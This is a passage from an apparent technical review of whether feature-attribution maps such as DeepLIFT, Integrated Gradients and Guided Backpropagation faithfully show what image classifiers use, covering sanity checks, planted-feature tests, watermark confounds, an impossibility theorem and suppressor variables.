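Nakkiran also reran the experiment with standard changes that were larger than Ilyas and colleagues had allowed. With a limit on the overall size of the change, the new network scored 33.2% on the correct labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones. With a limit on the change to each pixel, it scored 23.7% and 40.4%, so the visible content had more influence in that case. The hidden patterns were informative in both cases, but how much a network used them depended on the procedure. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that every network would learn such features.

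### Classifying from a few pixels

Adversarial changes add something to an image, so they don't show how much networks depend on patterns people can't notice in ordinary photographs. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) only removed information. They masked a CIFAR-10 image one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its original prediction, until 5% of the image was left (about 51 of 1,024 pixels).

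Three kinds of network, trained on whole images, classified these remnants with 92% to 95% accuracy, nearly the same as on the originals, and were slightly more confident on average. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing recognisable. They also showed remnants of 100 images to four people, who classified 19.2% correctly, compared with about 94% for people shown the full images.

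The gap is large, but the comparison favours the networks. The people saw no training examples, so their failure does not show that every feature in the remnants is undetectable to people. A network had also chosen the pixels to support its own answer, and that choice can itself reveal the class. If a network tends to keep a horizontal row of pixels whenever it classifies something as a ship, the positions of the pixels will indicate "ship" whatever their colours. Carter and colleagues found that new networks trained only on the remnants also scored 92% to 95%, and took this as proof of a real statistical pattern in the photographs, but part of that pattern could come from how the pixels were selected.

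Carter and colleagues avoided this difficulty in a control experiment by training networks on a random 5% of each image's pixels. The networks reached 50% to 54% accuracy. Random positions cannot reveal the class, so the values of a few dozen scattered pixels carry a good deal of information about it. Nobody tested people on the random pixels, and some of the information may be as simple as blue indicating sky.

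The remnants also differed between networks. One network classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design, trained on the same images, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. Apparently, many different small sets of pixels are enough to identify the class, and each network uses different ones. Someone who studied a single network's remnants or attribution maps might mistake one of many sufficient patterns for the feature that distinguishes the class.

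On ImageNet, the pixels that a network needed often lay outside the object. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. A network trained and tested on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for a network using whole images. Some of the pixels that Carter and colleagues call nonsensical are background that people can see in the whole image, such as the bamboo. They look meaningless only because the masking has removed everything around them.

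Carter et al. and Ilyas et al. both conclude that if a network relies on patterns that mean nothing to people, a faithful attribution map will look like nonsense, and a method designed to produce sensible-looking maps will hide what the network does. Researchers who discard messy maps could therefore discard the evidence they are looking for. But a poor method can also produce a messy map, so messiness alone does not show whether a map is faithful.

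### Radiologists and blurred mammograms

The people in those experiments were not experts, and they did a task that people do well. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) compared networks with ten radiologists on mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. They showed the images at nine levels of blur, from none to severe. Blurring removes fine detail and leaves broad areas of light and dark. If it harms the judgement of one reader, human or network, but not another's, the first must have been using fine detail that the second did not use.

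Each radiologist read the same 720 examinations and judged whether each breast contained a malignant lesion. They saw each examination only once, at a random degree of blur, because a radiologist who had already seen the sharp version might remember it. Five networks read every examination at every degree. To compare the two groups despite the gaps in the radiologists' data, Makino and colleagues fitted a model in which the probability of a positive answer is

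*σ*(*b* + *μ* + *γ* + *ν*)

where *σ* squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1, *b* depends on the type of lesion, *μ* on the particular examination, and *ν* on the habits of the individual reader. The remaining term, *γ*, is the effect of a given degree of blur on a given type of lesion. They also measured how well each group's answers separated malignant cases from the rest.

Blurring worsened the performance of both radiologists and networks on microcalcifications, which are tiny calcium deposits that look like white specks. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring had almost no effect on the radiologists but made the networks' predictions less confident and less accurate. When Makino and colleagues pooled the two types of lesion, networks and radiologists seemed equally sensitive to blur.

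The researchers then asked seven radiologists to mark the most suspicious regions in a smaller set of images, and blurred either the inside or the outside of those regions. For soft tissue lesions, blurring only the outside harmed the networks' predictions about as much as blurring the whole image. The networks were therefore using fine detail in places the radiologists considered less important. This is good evidence that the networks used something people did not, and the experiment required no attribution map.

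It is unclear whether the networks had found anything worth knowing. Networks trained on blurred images separated malignant soft tissue lesions from the other cases about as well as networks trained on sharp ones, so the fine detail gave them no advantage that they could not get from other information in the images. In a preprint of the study, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) called this detail "spurious" and suggested that the networks might rely on the borders of lesions while radiologists look at the bright interior. Radiologists can see borders too, so this would be a difference in habit rather than eyesight. The suggestion also fits poorly with the results of blurring separate regions, since a lesion's border would usually lie inside the region that a radiologist had marked. A feature that readers can do without is also not necessarily spurious, because two real signs of a disease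 can be redundant.

The preprint also claimed that networks and radiologists use different fine detail for microcalcifications, and that the detail networks use might include new signs of disease. The published version describes that comparison as inconclusive. Even the soft-tissue result is based on few cases, since the reader study included only 30 malignant soft-tissue lesions.

### Which parts of an image people rely on

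Blurring shows whether readers need fine detail but gives only a rough idea of where they look. In *Clicktionary*, Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) used an online game to map the parts of a picture that people need. One player sees the whole picture and uncovers small patches of it. The second sees only those patches and tries to name the object as early as possible. If the second player succeeds after *j* patches, the *i*-th patch scores *i*/*j*, so the patches uncovered just before recognition score highest. Averaging the scores over many pairs of players gives a map of how important each part of the picture is to people.

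The players agreed well with one another. Linsley and colleagues split them into two random groups, and the correlation between the groups' maps was 0.79 in one experiment and 0.60 in a second, where 1 would mean that both ranked every part of the picture identically. The correlation between the human maps and maps from a network called VGG16 was 0.33 when the network's maps were made with layer-wise relevance propagation, and 0.03, effectively zero, when they were made with a method based on sensitivity to small changes. Linsley and colleagues concluded that people and networks use different visual strategies.

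This conclusion depends on attribution maps being faithful. Linsley and colleagues directly compared maps from the two methods on a small set of images and found no correlation, even though both sets came from the same network. At least some of the apparent difference between people and the network could therefore come from the choice of method. The human maps are also limited because they record what a teacher thought would help another person, which might leave out cues that people use without being aware of them. *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) describes a later version of the game that replaced one player with a network to collect maps faster. People again agreed more with each other than with networks.

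Linsley and colleagues also describe an earlier study that did not use maps. Its researchers cropped or shrank pictures until any further reduction would stop people recognising the object. Networks showed no such sudden drop in recognition. They evidently missed something that people were using in the barely recognisable pictures, so people and networks can each use information that the other misses. Consistent with this, Linsley and colleagues found that guiding a network towards the parts people had chosen slightly improved its accuracy.

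### Regularities or artefacts

None of these experiments shows whether the patterns that networks use belong to the things in the pictures. Buckner argues that participants in the debate over adversarial examples wrongly assumed that such patterns must be either signal or noise, and overlooked artefacts. An artefact is a product of the way an instrument or a program processes its input, and it can be useful for prediction. A lens flare in a photograph indicates where the sun was, although there was no flare in the scene. Similarly, when engineers approximate a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots beside the jump, an effect called the Gibbs phenomenon. The overshoot marks the location of the jump accurately but gives a false value for its height.

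High accuracy on test images does not rule out artefacts, since artefacts can also predict labels. The test images in the relabelling experiment came from the same collections as the training images, so a pattern due to how people had gathered or compressed the photographs would have helped a network classify the test images just as a pattern due to the shape of deer would. The experiment supports the claims that networks use non-robust features and that these features are informative, but it does not show where the information comes from.

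However, people's inability to see a pattern is no reason to call it an artefact. Buckner gives the example of birds with four types of colour receptor, which see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. The philosopher W. V. Quine held that people can place some trust in the similarities they naturally notice, because noticing them helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives no reason to distrust similarities people fail to notice, especially in subjects such as protein folding, which had no bearing on their ancestors' survival.

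*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of pattern. The first kind are small patterns that look meaningless on their own but occur together with recognisable features, and the second are artefacts of the dataset that occur independently of them. A few pixels of fur texture might belong to the first kind, and the camera speckle in the wheat example to the second. The same data may contain both. If many non-robust features are of the first kind, people may be able to interpret more of them than the noise-like appearance of adversarial changes suggests.

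Buckner proposes ways to tell artefacts from real features. One is to trace which choices in a network's design produce which patterns, as engineers did to find the cause of checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images. Another is triangulation, which means applying several methods to the same question and trusting a feature more if it keeps appearing. Ilyas and colleagues' results offer some support of this kind, since five network designs all learned from changes computed for one of them. But every network trained on the wheat photographs would find the speckle, so triangulation also requires photographs from other sources.

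Buckner's last proposal is to test a pattern by intervention. If chemists could use a pattern that a network had found in proteins to make a protein fold in a chosen way, the pattern would probably not be an artefact. He accepts that this test may be too demanding for some sciences. It would be too demanding for the wheat, because trimming the longer hairs would not turn one variety into the other, even though the hairs are a real difference between them.

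## Does an attribution map show what the model uses?

It is hard to check whether an attribution map is faithful on real data, because researchers usually do not know what the model uses. So they have tested attribution methods indirectly, for example by scrambling the network or planting a feature in the data. Few of these tests have included DeepLIFT, so some of the evidence about it comes from tests of similar methods.

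### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, began with a minimal requirement. A network's weights store what it has learned, so a map that describes the network should change a great deal when its weights are replaced with random numbers. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output and recomputing the maps after each step. They did the same with small networks trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format.

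As the model's trained weights were replaced with random ones, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed nearly the same, even when no trained weights were left. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) reported that a bug in the code had exaggerated this result, and the maps do change once the early layers are random. But randomising only the last layer still left the Guided Backpropagation map unchanged, although that layer determines the class.

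For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs and compared only the sizes of the scores, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of the bird in one photograph was still visible after several steps. This is because both methods multiply by the input. Even if the gradient is pure noise, bright pixels tend to get large scores and dark pixels small ones, so the image remains visible in the map. DeepLIFT, which Adebayo and colleagues did not test, also multiplies, by the input's difference from the reference. Someone who sees only the sizes of the scores could therefore mistake a random network's map for a trained network's.

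In their other test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks gave the shuffled label for over 95% of the training images. Such a network has memorised arbitrary answers and does no better than chance on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed. The Guided Backpropagation map changed too, but it still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so it looked like a sensible explanation even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

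Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its output closely resembled some attribution maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. The researchers traced part of the resemblance to the design of convolutional networks. In a network with a single small filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the map shows edges even if the filter's weights are random.

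### Does the result depend on the task?

The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a random network's map might mark it, just as a correct map for a trained network would. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this similarity does not count against the attribution method. ImageNet has the same problem to a lesser degree, since its photographs tend to show one centred object.

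They designed tasks in which a correct map would have to differ from a random network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. In a third, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on all of these tasks, with maps that differed clearly from those of a random network. In the tasks with two objects, its maps marked the one that determined the label.

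Yona and Greenfeld examined only Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient, and they conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to choose between methods. Their objection does not affect an earlier finding by Sixt and colleagues, who showed mathematically why several methods give the same map whichever class the user asks about. These methods pass scores back from the output to the input using only positive multipliers. Suppose a network has two classes, and each step back turns a pair of scores (*p*, *q*) into (2*p* + *q*, *p* + 2*q*). Starting from (1, 0) to explain one class gives (2, 1), then (5, 4), then (14, 13). Starting from (0, 1) to explain the other gives (13, 14) after three steps. The two maps are already nearly identical, and more layers would bring them closer. If each step includes a negative multiplier, as in (*p* − *q*, *p* + *q*), the same starting points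 lead after three steps to (−2, 2) and (−2, −2), which are still at right angles to each other, as they were at the start.

Sixt and colleagues tested eight methods that alter the ordinary backward pass, on networks that included the standard image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Only DeepLIFT produced maps that depended properly on the later layers. The methods that failed included Deconvolution, an older relative of Guided Backpropagation, and the usual version of LRP-αβ, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that weights positive contributions more heavily than negative ones. With one LRP-αβ setting, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost the same for a single photograph.

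DeepLIFT passed because it tracks negative contributions and lets them interact with positive ones during the backward pass. Sixt and colleagues confirmed this by removing the interaction, after which DeepLIFT failed like the others. The test shows that DeepLIFT's maps depend on the whole network, but not that the high scores fall in the right places, since a map could change with every weight and still be wrong.

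*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that the maps produced by the methods that fail represent the input information that enters the decision, rather than scores of the inputs. If so, the maps might help a person see what information reached the output, but their brightness would not measure how much each input contributed.

### Removing pixels and retraining

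Another way to test a map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and see whether the network's accuracy falls. But accuracy may fall only because the altered images are unlike anything in the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") to avoid this problem. Researchers delete the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, then train a new network on the altered training images. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the deleted pixels contained information that the rest of the image could not replace.

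Several popular methods do badly on this test. Sixt and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation ranked pixels worse than a random ordering did, so the test does not separate methods that depend on the later layers from methods that don't. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied the test to CIFAR-10 and included DeepSHAP, an extension of DeepLIFT. With DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

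ROAR doesn't directly measure faithfulness, so this result is weaker evidence against DeepLIFT's family than it looks. Suppose two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are equally informative, and a network uses only *x*₁. A faithful map marks *x*₁. After researchers delete it and retrain, the new network uses *x*₂ and is just as accurate, so the faithful map scores poorly. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. It applies strongly to CIFAR-10, where Carter and colleagues found that networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels still classified about half the images correctly. ROAR's inventors themselves note that if several features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.

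*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) shows that the test also favours blurry maps. This is probably because the test removes solid patches when a map is blurry but scattered pixels when it is sharp, and a network can guess the values of scattered pixels from their neighbours. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, smoothing one method's map improved its result to match those of two methods that had scored better.

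Redundancy also limits what people can learn from a faithful map. If two features are strongly correlated, one training run may produce a network that relies on the first, and another may produce an equally accurate network that relies on the second. A faithful ranking must then change between runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) formally proves that, with such features, no ranking can be both faithful and stable while ranking every pair. A researcher who maps a single network could therefore miss an informative feature because that network used the correlated one instead.

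### Planted features

A hidden feature seems most likely when a model appears to outperform people on a hard task. Zhou and colleagues imitated this situation. In their version, the model succeeds because of an artefact that entered the data by accident during collection. They chose pairs of bird species that are easy to confuse, such as two kinds of tern, and collected 1,200 photographs of each species.

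Zhou and colleagues changed a set of bird photographs so that a network could predict the labels well only by using an alteration they had made. They gave each photograph one of two new labels at random, which made the birds useless for predicting it. They then altered the photographs with one of the two labels by blurring a region, changing its brightness or hue, adding noise, or adding a watermark. The random labels were necessary because a network could still have used the birds if every photograph of one species had simply been given a watermark. Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier test, where a planted background was supposed to be the only thing the network used, but a network trained on the images could reach high accuracy from the foreground alone.

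Of 100 networks, 70 classified more than 95% of the test images correctly. A faithful map for such a network should put nearly all its score inside the altered region. The best of the five methods, SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, put 69% there on average. The altered region covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have put 40% there. SHAP's maps therefore pointed towards the artefact, but almost a third of the score was in places that had no bearing on the label. The other methods did worse. These were the plain gradient, a smoothed version of it, Grad-CAM, and LIME, which hides parts of the image and measures the effect on the output.

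The methods often marked a watermark when it was present but not the empty place where it was missing, even though a network can use its absence as evidence for the other label. SHAP marked larger watermarks better than small ones, but for every other combination of method and alteration, performance showed no consistent trend with visibility. No method was reliable on the fainter alterations, which are the ones people most need a map to find.

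Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment on beer reviews, using a feature that is visible but easy to overlook. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in the rest. The network learned to predict the labels from these articles almost perfectly. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of its total attention weight, which some researchers read as a measure of each word's importance. That is slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

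Zhou and colleagues recommend a precaution that works for any attribution method, including DeepLIFT, which they did not test. Before studying the real model, researchers can plant a known feature in their own data, train a network that has to use it, and check whether the map highlights it. The planted feature should resemble the kind they hope to discover, because a method that finds a large watermark may still miss a change in texture.

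### The watermark and the horses

In one well-known success for attribution maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a network that distinguished photographs of horses and cars. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class than in the other, so the network could use it as a shortcut. Many people took this as evidence that attribution maps can expose what a model has learned.

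In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attribution map would highlight a watermark even if the watermark carried no information about the class. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, the watermark, a pale, translucent logo, appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the balanced version it appeared on half of each, and in the third version it appeared on none. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five data splits and five random initializations.

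The networks trained on the confounded version used the watermark. The table shows the probability that a network assigned a higher "dog" score to a random dog than to a random cat, so guessing would give 0.50.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested on images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded images | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced images | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
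| Images without watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row falls from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stops matching the class. The second row is flat, as expected for networks for which the watermark carried no information about the class.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of each test image, one with the watermark and one without, and computed maps for all the networks with five methods. They measured how strongly each map marked the watermark's area, using the sizes of the scores and ignoring their signs:

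relative importance = (average score of the watermark's pixels) / (average score of all pixels in the image)

The ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one for all three kinds of network. The next table gives R², the share of the variation in this ratio that each factor explains.

| Method | Whether the test image has a watermark | Whether the watermark matched the class in training (confounded versus balanced) |
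|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% |

An edge detector, which does not use the network at all, gave a similar pattern, with 39% in the first column. The raw brightness of the image gave 51%. The scores were slightly but consistently higher for the confounded networks, so what the networks had learned did affect the scores somewhat. But the difference was too small for anyone to tell from a map whether a watermark was a shortcut.

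In the horse photographs, the network may well have used the watermark. But a map of this kind would probably have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not used it, so the highlighting was weak evidence of a shortcut. The researchers found stronger evidence by looking at the data, where the watermark was more common in one class.

Clark and colleagues go further and say that the maps are largely independent of the model, but their own results don't fully support this. Networks trained without watermarks did worse on watermarked images (0.87 and 0.85, compared with 0.90), so the watermark did affect their outputs, and a faithful map should mark it to some extent. The balanced networks might also have used the watermark as a suppressor, to correct the pixels underneath. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a marked feature can be uninformative than that the maps are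 unfaithful. The confounded version does count against the maps' faithfulness, because a missing watermark was as good a clue to "cat" as its presence was to "dog", yet the maps gave the empty area no more than an average score.

### Bright pixels and the reference

A further experiment helps explain the high scores. Image files usually code black as 0 and white as 1. Clark and colleagues reversed the code and trained new networks, which were about as accurate as the old ones. The pictures and the edge detector's output had not changed. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermarked area now scored lower than the same area without a watermark. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark higher scores.

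The reversal makes sense for methods that multiply by the input or by its difference from a reference of zero. A pale watermark is far from zero under the usual code and close to it under the reversed one. Under the usual code, a bright object therefore stands out on the map largely because it is bright, as it does in the picture.

Clark and colleagues found the same with overall lightness. They used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, and in the confounded version they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. The networks relied heavily on lightness, and their score fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when it no longer matched the class. But four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright images and less in dark ones, whatever the network had learned. The fifth, Deconvolution, correctly gave lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened images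 only when the network had learned to use it. Deconvolution fails the test of Sixt and colleagues, however, so whether a method passes one test of faithfulness is a poor guide to whether it will pass another.

DeepLIFT was not one of the five methods tested, but LRP-ε and Integrated Gradients are closely related to it. With the Rescale rule and a black reference, DeepLIFT's scores match those of LRP-ε exactly in ReLU networks without biases, and they are usually very close to those of Integrated Gradients. The networks in this study probably had biases, but this version of DeepLIFT would still very likely mark the watermark whether or not it was informative. The result applies less well to DeepLIFT with another reference, and there is no direct evidence about RevealCancel. The usual encoding of DNA gives every letter that is present the same value, so no letter is "brighter" than another,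 and this source of error has no obvious counterpart there.

For someone hoping to find a feature that people cannot see, this bias is in the wrong direction. With the usual settings, maps of photographs tend to mark bright areas and sharp edges, which already stand out to people, and the faint alterations in Zhou and colleagues' experiment were the ones that methods missed. A hidden feature could therefore get low scores while an obvious object nearby gets high ones. (Clark and colleagues did not test human vision or vary how visible the watermark was, and they used one fairly small network design, so the size of the bias in other settings is unknown.)

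The same bias can make a method look better than it is. Brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out from the tissue around them, so a map may mark them because they are conspicuous, and the method will appear to have found the disease. Clark and colleagues also warn against tuning a method until its maps match what experts have marked. Such a method may be unable to show a feature that the experts don't know about, even if the model uses it.

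### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on using a feature's score to infer what would happen if the feature changed, for example whether making a pixel brighter would raise the output or leave it unchanged. The limit applies to every attribution method with two specific properties, and no improvement in accuracy or computing power can remove it.

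A method is complete if the scores *φ* add up to the difference between the output on the input *x* and the average output over the references *X*:

Σⱼ *φ*ⱼ = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)]

It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get in a model that contained only its own function:

if *f*(*x*) = Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ), then *φ*ⱼ for *f* equals *φ* for *f*ⱼ alone

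Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. To see why completeness causes trouble, consider a model with one feature, whose value is 1 and whose reference value is 0. The feature's score must equal *f*(1) − *f*(0), so every complete method gives it the same score.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Effect of a small increase from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
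| the smaller of 3*x* and 2 − *x* | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| the smaller of 2*x* and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |

All three models have the same score, and a small ReLU network can compute any of them. Changing the output at 0 is an equally easy way to give different scores to models that behave identically near 1.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user wants to decide from the score which of two behaviours a model has near *x*. Let the specificity be the probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and the sensitivity the probability of correctly recognising the second, each taken for the least favourable model. Then for any rule the user might follow,

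specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the score can do better overall. This limit holds under two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its present value, and some of the reference must lie outside the range that interests the user. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near *x* with a wide range of behaviour elsewhere, as moderately sized ReLU networks are.

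DeepLIFT meets the requirement of completeness, because summation-to-delta is the same condition for a single reference (except in networks that multiply neurons together). It does not always meet the requirement of linearity, because its scores depend on how a network computes its output and not only on what the output is. For example, these two networks give the same output for every *a* and *b*:

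ReLU(ReLU(*a*) − 1 − ReLU(*b*)) and ReLU(ReLU(*a* − 1) − ReLU(*b*))

At *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, with references of zero, the Rescale rule gives *a* and *b* scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the left-hand expression, but 2 and −1 for the right-hand one. A network that computes *a* + *b*, adds the left-hand expression and subtracts the right-hand one always outputs *a* + *b*, because the two expressions are equal. Linearity therefore requires scores of 3 and 1, but DeepLIFT gives 2.5 and 1.5.

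The theorem as stated therefore does not cover DeepLIFT, but the argument behind it still applies. Each of the three models in the table has only one feature, so summation-to-delta alone forces DeepLIFT to give that feature a score of 1. Adding other features that have no connection to the output does not change this score. Without further assumptions, no one can infer from a DeepLIFT score how the output would respond to a small change in the feature. DNA is a different case because the proof is for features that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to features with more than a few possible values, but a position in a DNA sequence has only four.

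The theorem covers the worst case, and attribution methods might work better on real networks than on the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to a tenth of their range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. On simple tables of data, the plain gradient and other local methods could do better. On images, no method did much better than guessing. The image result is weak evidence about regions, however, because each "feature" was one pixel, and changing one pixel seldom affects a photograph's classification much.

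Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know about the model, then changing the input many times and recording the output. Sarpong and Commey likewise blame many failures of attribution methods on people using them to answer questions they were not designed for. Testing the model directly works well once a researcher has a feature in mind. A researcher looking for an unknown feature can still save time by using a map to choose where to make changes first. But given the bias towards bright and conspicuous areas, it would be sensible to change some of the areas that the map leaves dark as well.

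## Can a feature that the model uses mislead about the thing studied?

Even a perfectly faithful attribution map can mislead a researcher, because a model may use a feature that reveals nothing about the thing studied. The feature may be a suppressor, like the grey paper behind the wheat, which only helps the model cancel noise. Or it may predict the label because of a confounder, as the speckle from the old camera did.

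### Features that cancel noise

Suppose a researcher wants to recover a signal *s* from two measurements. One contains the signal plus some unrelated noise *d*, and the other contains only the noise:

*x*₁ = *s* + *d*

*x*₂ = *d*

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) applies this example to brain recordings, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two channels and the noise might be the heartbeat. The best linear model is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which equals *s* exactly, even though *x*₂ alone is useless for predicting *s*.

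If *s* is 1 and *d* is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT multiplies each input by its weight and gives scores of +4 and −3. These scores describe the model correctly, since the output would be 4 if *x*₂ were 0. But someone looking for the source of the signal would see a large score on *x*₂, which contains none of it.

The next table adds the cases in which the signal is −1 or the noise is −3.

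| *s* | *d* | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Score of *x*₁ | Score of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | −3 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −2 | 3 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −3 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −4 | 3 |

The average scores for *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 1 and 0 when *s* is 1, and −1 and 0 when *s* is −1. Comparing the averages for the two classes shows that only *x*₁ distinguishes them. But if the researcher ignores the signs, as Clark and colleagues did when they measured the importance of their watermark, the average size of the score is 3 for both features. Comparing signed averages also works this well only because this model is linear.

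A suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative feature. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ on average in *x*₁ but not in *x*₂, and the noise in *x*₁ tends to move in the opposite direction to the noise in *x*₂. The best linear classifier is then *x*₁ + 2*x*₂. Adding *x*₂ cancels much of the noise and raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the class from 0.83 to 0.92, although *x*₂ alone has a correlation of 0.04 with the class. A gradient map would give *x*₂ twice the score of *x*₁. DeepLIFT with a reference of zero would usually give *x*₂ a smaller but nonzero score, because *x*₂ varies less than *x*₁. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

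A suppressor can be a meaningful variable, such as a patient's sex, rather than noise. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. Suppose the normal level is 10 in women and 13 in men, and the disease adds 3. A reading of 13 could then come from an ill woman or a healthy man, so a good model has to take sex into account. A doctor who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis might wrongly conclude that one sex is more prone to the disease.

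### Must an important feature be informative?

Wilming and colleagues propose that an attribution method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. They tested methods against this criterion on synthetic images in which they knew which pixels were informative. Each image was the sum of a pattern that depended on the class, a distracting pattern that did not, and random noise. They trained linear classifiers on the images and applied a range of methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME and SHAP. Most of the methods could not distinguish the informative pixels from suppressors, which are pixels that have no association with the label but help the classifier cancel out the distracting pattern.

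A later paper gives the mathematics. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, studied two features, of which only *x*₁ differs between the classes. If the noise in the two has correlation *c* and standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, the best possible classifier weights them in the ratio

*w*₂ / *w*₁ = −*c* × *σ*₁ / *σ*₂

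The weight of *x*₂ is therefore zero only if the noise is uncorrelated. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all give *x*₂ a score. (The paper's formula for Integrated Gradients contains squares, which cannot arise from a linear model, but the correct formula, weight times difference from reference, leads to the same conclusion.) The paper does not analyse DeepLIFT, whose Linear rule also gives weight times difference from reference, so *x*₂ scores zero there only when it equals its reference value.

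A map that marks *x*₂ also passes two common tests of faithfulness, because the classifier performs worse when *x*₂ is deleted or its values are shuffled between examples. This is the right result for a test of faithfulness, since the classifier does use *x*₂, but it doesn't show whether *x*₂ is informative.

Altering an input until the classification changes has the same problem. In the first example, the smallest change that lowers the output from 1 to 0 moves the inputs from (4, 3) to (3.5, 3.5), so it alters the suppressor as much as the informative feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that changing a suppressor in the real world may not affect the thing the model predicts. For instance, calming the heartbeat would change *x*₂ but not the brain signal.

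The methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero all used statistics of the data as well as the model. One of them, which Haufe and colleagues call an activation pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, meaning how far the two rise and fall together across many examples:

*a*ⱼ = Cov(*x*ⱼ, *f*(*x*))

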